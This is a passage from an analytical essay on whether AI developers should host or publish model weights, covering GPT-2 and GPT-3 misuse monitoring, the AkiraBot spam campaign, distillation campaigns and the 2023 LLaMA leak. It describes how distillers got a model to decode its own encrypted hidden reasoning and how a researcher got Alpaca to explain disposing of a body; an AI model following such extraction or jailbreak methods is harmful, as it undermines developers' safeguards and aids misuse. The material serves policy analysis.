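The monitoring also mostly covered models weaker than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. Until August, OpenAI had released only the two smallest models, and the third had been out for less than three months when the company decided to release the fourth. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent, so the absence of misuse with weaker models was poor evidence about a stronger one. Solaiman and colleagues had also argued that the second tier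 posed little immediate risk because turning a model into a working spam tool is slow. If they were right, nine months may not have been long enough to see it happen.

OpenAI acknowledged most of these limits, and its phrase "so far" was accurate. Finding even one working spam operation through forum monitoring would have been a strong reason to stop, but finding none was only a weak reason to go ahead. By November, though, replicas and larger models had made the decision matter much less, so weak evidence may have been enough.

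Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the forecast five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing it to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of being right about when. By then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. OpenAI's list of malicious uses gave no dates, so nine months with little sign of misuse could not refute it. For GPT-3, in 2020, the company kept the weights on its own servers, where it could read users' requests instead of searching forums for signs of misuse.

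## What records of use showed about GPT-3 and later hosted models

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an API, which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and get a continuation back. OpenAI could therefore keep a record of every request.

### Three reasons for keeping the weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, while an API would let small businesses use the models too. Finally, OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would build with the models, and it wanted to be able to change who had access if harmful uses appeared.

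The last of these is an option-value argument, though OpenAI did not use the term. A company that hosts a model can start with a few users, watch what they do, and then add more or remove some. OpenAI would have given up that choice if it had published the weights.

OpenAI's need for revenue also gave it a reason to withhold GPT-3's weights, even if it thought the model was harmless, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware could have sold access in competition with it. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but we can't tell from the decision how much that argument influenced it. The cost of running the models is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since a developer can offer an API and also release the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

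Later events fit either motive. OpenAI gradually widened access to its hosted models, as it had said it would, but it did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. By then GPT-3 was long out of date, and OpenAI had five years of records of how people had used it.

OpenAI's controls were strict at first. It admitted customers to a private trial and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how risky it was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grass-roots campaigns. Academics could apply through a separate programme, but OpenAI initially admitted very few and soon had tens of thousands of applicants.

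### What the first two years of requests contained

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. It designed its first rules and detection tools for the risks its research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its programming model.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes that went far beyond disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

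OpenAI also used its control of the service to test its limits on the length of GPT-3's answers. It had set them because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study of longer text, OpenAI found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) later described banned accounts, probably from China, that had produced short comments and political cartoons, which fits this view. But the pilot involved only a small number of customers working with OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about what spammers would do with longer answers.

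Some of the lessons were about OpenAI's own mistakes. The company had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it might have. It put more effort into filtering for later models and offered customers InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which developers overwhelmingly preferred. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, the original model would have stayed in circulation whatever the company learned afterwards.

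Records of use are better evidence than the forum monitoring OpenAI relied on for GPT-2, because they show what people do with a model and not only what they discuss in public. They can also reveal misuse that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found that existing academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

However, "hundreds of actors" counts only the people OpenAI caught. The company did not say how many customers it had or what share of misuse it thought it had missed. If it caught four in five spammers but only one in five propagandists, its records would contain four spammers for every propagandist even if there were equal numbers of each. The review is therefore good evidence that people used GPT-3 for medical spam, but weaker evidence that influence operations were rare. Skilled propagandists may also have avoided a service that vetted its customers and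 could read their requests.

The count also did not measure harm. OpenAI did not report how many people saw the medical spam or bought anything because of it. It wrote that its internal studies of social impact had often "raised more questions than answers", and said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Figures on detection rates and total use would have let outsiders judge how well the controls worked.

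A developer that publishes weights cannot collect records like these, because the model runs on other people's computers. The developer can count downloads, read research and wait for victims or security companies to report misuse. Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can keep logs, but each company sees only its own customers, and anyone who wants to avoid those logs can run the model privately. The developer also could not repeat OpenAI's experiment with length limits, because users would set the limits themselves.

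### The claim about state hackers

OpenAI (2024) looked back on both releases in a March 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that had asked for comments on models with public weights. OpenAI wrote that it had become confident enough to publish the full GPT-2 because it had not observed significant misuse. This account omits the small gain in credibility over the previous version, which the company had also cited in 2019, and the fact that other groups had already published models of similar power. On GPT-3, OpenAI repeated its arguments about revenue and adjustable access but dropped the one about the cost of running the model.

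OpenAI also had a new example, in which it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. It argued that it could not have done this if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

This is right about any group that would have run its own copy, because OpenAI would have had no logs of its use and no account to close. A government can also afford the hardware. But OpenAI assumed that every group would have run its own copy. By October 2025, anyone could download capable models such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's own gpt-oss, yet OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still describes propagandists and people running phishing campaigns who used ChatGPT. Some of them presumably preferred its convenience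 or quality to the privacy of their own copy. If GPT-4's weights had been public, OpenAI would probably still have caught some careless groups but missed those that ran the model themselves.

OpenAI also did not show that closing the accounts prevented any attacks. In the same submission, it said that an open-weight developer's weaker safeguards had limited consequences for the time being, because even OpenAI's most capable models were not especially risky. If so, the hackers had gained little from GPT-4, and losing access did little to hinder them. A ban would matter more for a model that substantially increased its users' ability to cause harm.

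Banned users can also switch to another company's model. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said that it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several companies' models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had come back after earlier action against it and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but not what the operation did with them there.

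A developer can still learn much more from logs than how someone uses its model. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused. The user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence about activities that did not necessarily depend on its model. If the user had run an open-weight model instead, its developer would not have seen either request.

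### Spam that went unnoticed

A developer can act on its logs only if it notices the misuse in them. *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that spammed small businesses through their websites' contact forms and chat windows. The program copied text from each site and sent it to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, instructing the model to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages. It then posted the reply, which advertised a dubious service for improving search rankings. Each message was different, so filters that look for repeated text were less likely to block it.

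The program's logs from January 2025 listed more than 80,000 websites that it had spammed and 11,000 failed attempts. Across all the logs, it had targeted more than 420,000 websites. OpenAI disabled the spammers' access key after SentinelLABS reported the campaign.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says the activity went unnoticed for four months, about as long as the spam program took to reach those sites. The true period was probably longer, at about seven months. The files that SentinelLABS found date from September 2024 up to its report, which Paganini (2025) covered in *AkiraBot* in April 2025.

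OpenAI had anticipated this kind of misuse, listing spam among its feared uses for GPT-2 in 2019 and among its grounds for ending access in 2020. Every version of AkiraBot used one of two OpenAI access keys, which should have made the campaign easier to spot. But each request on its own looked like an ordinary one for marketing copy. To detect the campaign, OpenAI would have had to notice that the same customer was sending almost the same instruction about many thousands of unrelated businesses, which some legitimate advertising agencies might also do.

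Stricter checks on new customers might have helped. By March 2022, OpenAI had ended the waiting list for its API, saying it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that the leading American companies had had "mixed success" preventing misuse, which they had to balance against keeping their products easy to use. Even quick detection might not have stopped AkiraBot for long, since many open-weight models could probably have written its short advertisements.

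### What distillation takes for good

Closing an account does not stop another company from training its own model on answers it has already collected. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns that people who distil a model without permission can reproduce its core abilities without its safety measures.

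Individual requests in a distillation attack can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A model's reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller. Recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI hides most of this text from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract it. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decode it and write it out, without breaking the encryption themselves.

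*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first activity in the distillation campaign to 1 July and counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when the company said it had fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that technology offered a way to solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

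OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It published no evidence for the attribution, citing security reasons. OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the flaw, but neither step could recover reasoning the operators had already copied.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, had made a much broader accusation earlier that month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also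 allege that distillation was the core of how the companies developed AI, and that the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers that hid who the customer was.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published R1, so the agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The models they list for Moonshot include GPT-3, which was five years old by then, and a gpt-oss model whose weights anyone could download.

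China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. It also accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures against any action to suppress Chinese companies. Most of the reply defended distillation and did not address what each company had done. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

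A developer cannot undo the distillation of its model, whether that distillation is fair competition or theft. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil. If the Chinese developers then publish the weights of their own models, nobody can withdraw the abilities those models have acquired.

The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the shutdown in June, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for about a month at most before K3 appeared in July. If the agencies are right, a competitor can extract something useful from a hosted model within weeks, whereas OpenAI's review of GPT-3 came out almost two years after the API opened. The short period of access is also a reason to doubt that Fable 5 accounted for much of K3's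 ability.

Developers have since made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the company's own defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, those trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but it does not reverse the gains in models that have already learned from it.

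These defences have drawbacks for honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would give a wrongly suspected customer worse answers with no explanation.

Distillation also affects whether hosting a model is better than withholding it. In the first section's invented example, hosting is worth 4.5 more than withholding, and the developer loses 13.5 if a rival publishes an equivalent model before the developer learns whether its own is dangerous. Hosting makes that loss more likely if it lets rivals distil the model. It remains the better choice only if it raises the probability of the loss by less than about 33 percentage points, for example from 20% to no more than 53%. The developer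 could tolerate a larger increase if the distilled model had only some of the original's dangerous abilities, because it would do less harm.

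## What the LLaMA leak of 2023 showed

Meta tried a compromise between hosting a model and publishing it. It gave the weights free to researchers it had approved, under a licence that banned commercial use. Ten months after Meta first did this, somebody leaked one of its models, LLaMA, to the public.

### The precedent of OPT-175B

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3 in size and performance. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for sharing the weights. Outsiders could study a very large model, and they would not have to use energy training their own. Anyone could download the eight smaller versions, which had up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for access to the largest.

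Zhang and colleagues had found OPT-175B more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text. They had left out the known remedies because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. They thought such models were not ready for commercial use, and hoped a research licence would lead people to measure the flaws before anyone built products. This concern is mainly about honest companies releasing products too soon. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) also presents the licence as a way to "prevent misuse", but fraudsters have little reason to obey it.

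By late July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations and individuals in 49 countries. Staff checked each application by hand and favoured people with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Meta intended to learn from these researchers before it considered wider access. This resembled OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, except that Meta increased the number of users rather than the number of models available.

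### What Meta had tested

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), restricted access to large models had held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta would decide applications for access case by case. It justified the non-commercial licence in the same words it had used for OPT-175B.

With LLaMA, Meta required researchers to apply for access to every size of the model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, though it was less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics processor. Meta's software for OPT-175B needed 16 processors, so a leaked copy of LLaMA would be useful to far more people than a leaked copy of OPT-175B.

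Touvron and colleagues tested the models for toxic language, stereotypes and truthfulness. The models continued about 100,000 opening phrases, and an outside program scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The largest model averaged 0.128, and 0.141 when the prompt asked for polite and respectful text. It showed slightly less stereotyping than GPT-3 overall but more stereotyping about religion. On questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, it answered truthfully 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues warned that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

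These tests mostly concern what happens when a well-meaning person uses the model. The truthfulness test, for instance, measures how often a model repeats a falsehood to someone who wants the truth, not how well it writes lies on request. Touvron and colleagues reported no tests of fraud or phishing, and their main text does not discuss what would happen if the weights reached people Meta had not approved.

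The New York Times (2023) reports that Meta's legal and policy teams resisted an open release, warning that people with bad intentions might get the technology and that Meta would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that an open release could attract regulators. But OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a sensation, Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly, and a team in Paris had a model almost ready.

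### From the application form to the torrent

Meta sent approved applicants a link to download the files. Within about a week, someone calling themselves "llamanon" had posted a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to 2 March, and The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* to 3 March. People download pieces of a torrented file from one another's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down.

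Somebody then proposed an edit to Meta's LLaMA project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to add the torrent link. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the edit mocked the application process. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* complained that the link had been there for days.

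Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who published his account under the name shawwn, started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included the leaker's personal download link, apparently by mistake. The link still worked, so Presser used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers and told others how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then copied the files to a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads, and had a replacement running 90 minutes later. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

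Meta also tried to remove copies from websites. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a copyright complaint to GitHub about one user's copy, which went offline. The head of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. None of this affected the torrent or the copies people already had.

Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It would not tell The Verge whether the leaked files were genuine, but an engineer who compared them with the official version found they matched. Meta said it would not end its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

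### Why one recipient was enough

A developer that shares weights with many people needs every one of them to keep the files private. If each of *N* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,000 recipients and a 0.5% chance that each one leaks, this is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%.

The New York Times says Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers, but it doesn't say how many had the files when they leaked. The table applies the formula to several gated releases, using three invented values of *p*.

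| Recipients | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (OpenAI's partner institutions for GPT-2) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 30 (research teams with the largest Grover) | 14% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 668 (OPT-175B by July 2022) | 96% | 28% | 13% |
| 4,000 (LLaMA) | Over 99.9% | 86% | 55% |

No leak of OPT-175B seems to have made the news before LLaMA's. A third party did at some point post a converted copy on Hugging Face as *OPT 175B NumPy*, but it is unclear whether Meta had agreed to this. If we count one leak among the roughly 4,700 recipients of the two models, *p* is about 0.02%. That is probably too low for a model as desirable as LLaMA, because few people could have run OPT-175B, so there was less reason to leak it, and the other LLaMA recipients could no longer leak that model once it was public.

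The formula also assumes that recipients act independently. If one mistake in vetting admits a group of unreliable people, leaks will cluster, and the chance of at least one will be lower than the table shows for the same average *p*. On the other hand, a single approved "recipient" may be a laboratory where dozens of people can copy the files.

A developer could try to reduce *p* by making leaks traceable. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, suggested that developers could hide a different mark in each copy of a model, much as film studios hide marks in advance copies for critics. Presser believed that Meta could already identify the leaker from the download link. The threat of exposure might deter some people, but even if it cut *p* tenfold, from 0.5% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 4,000 recipients would still be 86%. The threat would also do little to prevent leaks from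 recipients whose computers are hacked.

Reducing *N* works better but defeats much of the purpose of sharing the model. To keep the chance of a leak below 5% at *p* = 0.05%, Meta could have approved only about 100 recipients, when more than 100,000 people had asked for access.

### Two forecasts about misuse

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," as quoted in The Verge. He called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea", presumably because LLaMA could write a different message for each victim and no provider could stop a fraudster by closing their account.

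Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected much less harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that slightly weaker models had been public for years and that they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that the cost of writing held criminals back. The hard part for spammers is finding the few people who will fall for a scam, and some deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply.

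Narayanan and Kapoor also thought it unlikely that malicious use had gone unreported, because people had reported plenty of other misuse, such as students cheating and machine-written stories swamping a science-fiction magazine. But teachers and editors often have reason to suspect that a machine wrote what they are reading, while the victim of a phishing email may never learn who or what wrote it. We should therefore expect fewer reports of machine-written fraud even if it is just as common as other misuse.

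Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that if reports of malicious use were still absent after a few months, people should reconsider how large the risk was. A lack of reports would have been weaker evidence for their view than a flood of reports would have been against it, for the same reason that OpenAI's search of forums revealed little about skilled users of GPT-2. They also asked social media platforms to measure how much misinformation came from language models, which would have made this test more informative.

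Others disagreed about how hard the model would be to use. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint, since most people could not run the largest version. Presser expected people to have something like ChatGPT on their own laptops within a year or two. LLaMA itself only continued a passage of text and had not been trained for conversation.

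### What people built from the weights

Presser's forecast soon looked cautious. In mid-March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that could follow instructions. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on examples generated by one of OpenAI's hosted models, an early case of distillation.

The researchers put a public demo of Alpaca online. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, one of them, Moussa Doumbouya, got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write in support of Hitler's views. He told colleagues that distributing it would be like leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford soon removed the demo. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, cited growing concern about misuse. Other press reports mentioned false answers and rising costs.

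Stanford could shut down its own website, but other groups kept fine-tuning LLaMA on Alpaca's training examples. The leak was not responsible for Alpaca itself, since a university laboratory was the kind of applicant Meta wanted to approve. The leak mattered more for hobbyists and companies that Meta would have turned away, and for anyone who wanted a modified version without applying for the original.

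The hardware needed to run LLaMA also shrank quickly. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop by storing each weight less precisely. The 13-billion-parameter version takes up 26 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that version running on a MacBook Pro. Biderman had been right about the largest model, but the smaller ones were good enough for many purposes. Meta could not have reversed this by improving its vetting, and a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to allow for software that does not exist yet.

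### The senators' questions

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that when people abuse a model, a company can update and control it more effectively if it is centralised. They also reported that when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it.

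The senators' main charge was that Meta had "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release". They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely. The leak arithmetic supports their criticism, as do the published tests, none of which addressed a leak. But if the later account of Meta's internal argument is correct, the senators went too far in suggesting that the company had given misuse little thought.

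The letter contained nine numbered questions, with answers due by 15 June. The most relevant to irreversible release were:

- what assessment Meta had made of the chance and consequences of LLaMA reaching unauthorised people
- how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them
- what it had done since the leak to track copies and their use in fraud or spam
- whether it had considered an API, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's computers
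- whether it had rules for when a model was too capable or too large to make public

The question about a restricted environment was useful because Meta had a real alternative. It could have let researchers examine and retrain LLaMA on its own machines without taking a copy away, and it could have ended their access. Meta would have had to pay for the computing, and some academics would have disliked that Meta could watch their research. The question about size was less useful because LLaMA was much more capable for its size than OPT. Meta had let anyone download a version of OPT with 66 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest LLaMA had.

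VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week. Meta does not seem to have published a reply. Answers to the letter's first three questions would have been the best available evidence on how Meta's gated release had worked.

Several experts told VentureBeat that the senators were wrong about the danger. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, considered the risk acceptable because LLaMA was weaker than the best hosted models and not dramatically larger than earlier public ones. He added that a research institute backed by the UAE government had since published a better model, Falcon, with 40 billion parameters. If he was right, withholding LLaMA would have delayed public access to a model at least as good by only about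 three months.

Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped create a widely used spam filter, said that spammers would not use LLaMA or any other language model because they had much cheaper methods. The AkiraBot spam campaign later showed he was wrong about language models in general. But its operators used OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini, so the campaign does not show that spammers wanted leaked weights.

### How much the leak can tell us

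The leak is good evidence about how fast weights can spread, because Meta had tried to keep control of them. The files became public within about a week of the announcement, and Presser replaced a disabled link in less time than Meta had taken to disable it. We should expect much the same for any model that many people want and can store.

The leak is much weaker evidence about harm. The senators had strong reason to look for misuse, and after three months they cited two examples specific to LLaMA: people using it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford's Alpaca demonstration. A large and obvious wave of abuse in those months is therefore unlikely, but there are no logs to show how many fraudsters quietly used the model.

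Even a perfect count of fraudulent emails from 2023 would not show whether the LLaMA leak increased fraud. ChatGPT had opened to the public three months before LLaMA, and other open-weight models followed within months. An increase in fraud could have come from any of them, or from something unrelated to AI. Researchers would need to know which model wrote each message and what the sender would have used without LLaMA to isolate the leak's effect.

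Later reports are even harder to connect to the leak. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta said its licence prohibited military use. By then Meta had openly published Llama 2, which also came in that size, so the researchers would not have needed a leaked copy. The case does show that a licence can do little to stop users in another country's armed forces.

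Meta could at least see how popular the leaked model was. Developers liked it because it was free and very capable, according to Fortune (2024). That summer, Meta's leaders debated whether to release its successor. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had already told The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 openly and allowed most companies to use it commercially. In December, Slashdot ran the headline *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology* (2023), though Meta had no records of what most people had done with the weights.

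## Open releases justified by what was already available

While Meta was vetting applicants for OPT-175B and LLaMA, other developers let anyone download their weights. Their published reasons come down to five arguments:

- other groups will build such models anyway
- safety research needs access to the weights
- defenders gain at least as much from a release as attackers
- openness keeps a few companies from controlling the technology
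- the model adds little to the risk that already exists

Developers usually combined several of these and seldom said which one mattered most.

### A public version of GPT-3

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build and publish a model like GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had held back his own copy of GPT-2 the year before. In *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), EleutherAI said it was "quite certain" that publication would be good for society, mainly because of the safety research it would allow. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, requires the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. Because GPT-3 had not led to an AI takeover, EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world, and it wanted people to study them before more dangerous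 ones arrived.

That observation says little about fraud or propaganda. It also came from a hosted service whose owner reviewed each application before it went live.

EleutherAI's second argument was that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed how simple the method was. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that it led replications by about six months at best, and listed six large models from other groups. Two of these, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were older than GPT-3 and much smaller. Huawei's PanGu-α and Naver's HyperCLOVA matched GPT-3 in size about a year after the paper.

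However, organisations that build a model do not always publish it. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe the model EleutherAI eventually released, which had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. To their knowledge, it was the largest of its type with public weights. Nobody could download a model as big as GPT-3 until July 2022, more than two years after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's prediction was roughly right for rich organisations but much too early for everyone else.

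EleutherAI thought that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that they could afford to build their own models. It gave no data for these figures, though its argument depends on them. Leahy told VentureBeat that the trend towards cheap, convincing digital content would continue whatever EleutherAI did, and that its main influence would be to give academics and others with few resources access to these models. But a release also helps poorly funded fraudsters, so the benefits outweigh the harm only if those fraudsters do little damage or if there are far more academics.

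EleutherAI also compared language models to Photoshop, which society had adapted to without banning. It accused large companies of "security theatre" for putting their models behind a paid API and presenting this as a contribution to safety.

EleutherAI made one exception to its policy. It would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what the model might do. EleutherAI did not mention that a release is irreversible, but the exception makes most sense for that reason, since if it could have taken the model back, it could have released it and watched what happened.

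### Licences in place of control

People had to wait for BLOOM. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers organised by Hugging Face, trained it on text in 46 human languages, using a French public supercomputer. The project argued mainly that only a few rich companies could build such models, and that they mostly built them for English.

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but attached a Responsible AI Licence that forbids certain uses, including spreading false information to harm people, interpreting medical results, and making automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions. BigScience based the list on what it thought the model was unsuited to, and did not present evidence about how often people would misuse it.

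BigScience's licence was a contract, unlike the code of conduct that Salesforce attached to CTRL. A hospital's lawyers would read it and the hospital would probably comply, so the licence could prevent some careless uses by respectable organisations. But BigScience had no usage logs, and it would have had to identify a fraudster before it could enforce the terms against them.

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on an ordinary gaming computer, in August 2022 under a very similar licence. The licence reserved the company's right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. But after publishing the model, Stability AI had no technical means of doing either to a copy on somebody else's machine.

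Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told TechCrunch that the technology would become widespread anyway and that its net benefit would be "immensely positive". He told The New York Times that he trusted people and the community more than an unelected central body. He cited no study of misuse. The software came with a filter for explicit images, which users could switch off.

When Stable Diffusion was released, OpenAI offered a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, only as a hosted service that blocked many kinds of images. Stable Diffusion therefore added little for people who could already make the images they wanted with DALL-E 2, but a great deal for people who wanted images it blocked. Some of the latter group later used Stable Diffusion to cause serious harm. A developer judging what a release adds has to consider what the likely misusers could already get.

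### Meta's argument from the balance of power

After the LLaMA leak, Meta stopped vetting applicants. Its licence for Llama 2, published in July 2023, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve rival language models. These terms protected Meta from competitors, while a separate policy prohibited harmful uses. Meta's researchers acknowledged that not everyone who uses AI has good intentions, but argued that an open release would be a net benefit if done safely.

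Zuckerberg gave a fuller defence of open releases in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He proposed that people judging a model's harm start by asking whether it makes harm easier than information quickly found with a search engine already does. Meta tested Llama 3.1 in this way for some weapons before releasing it.

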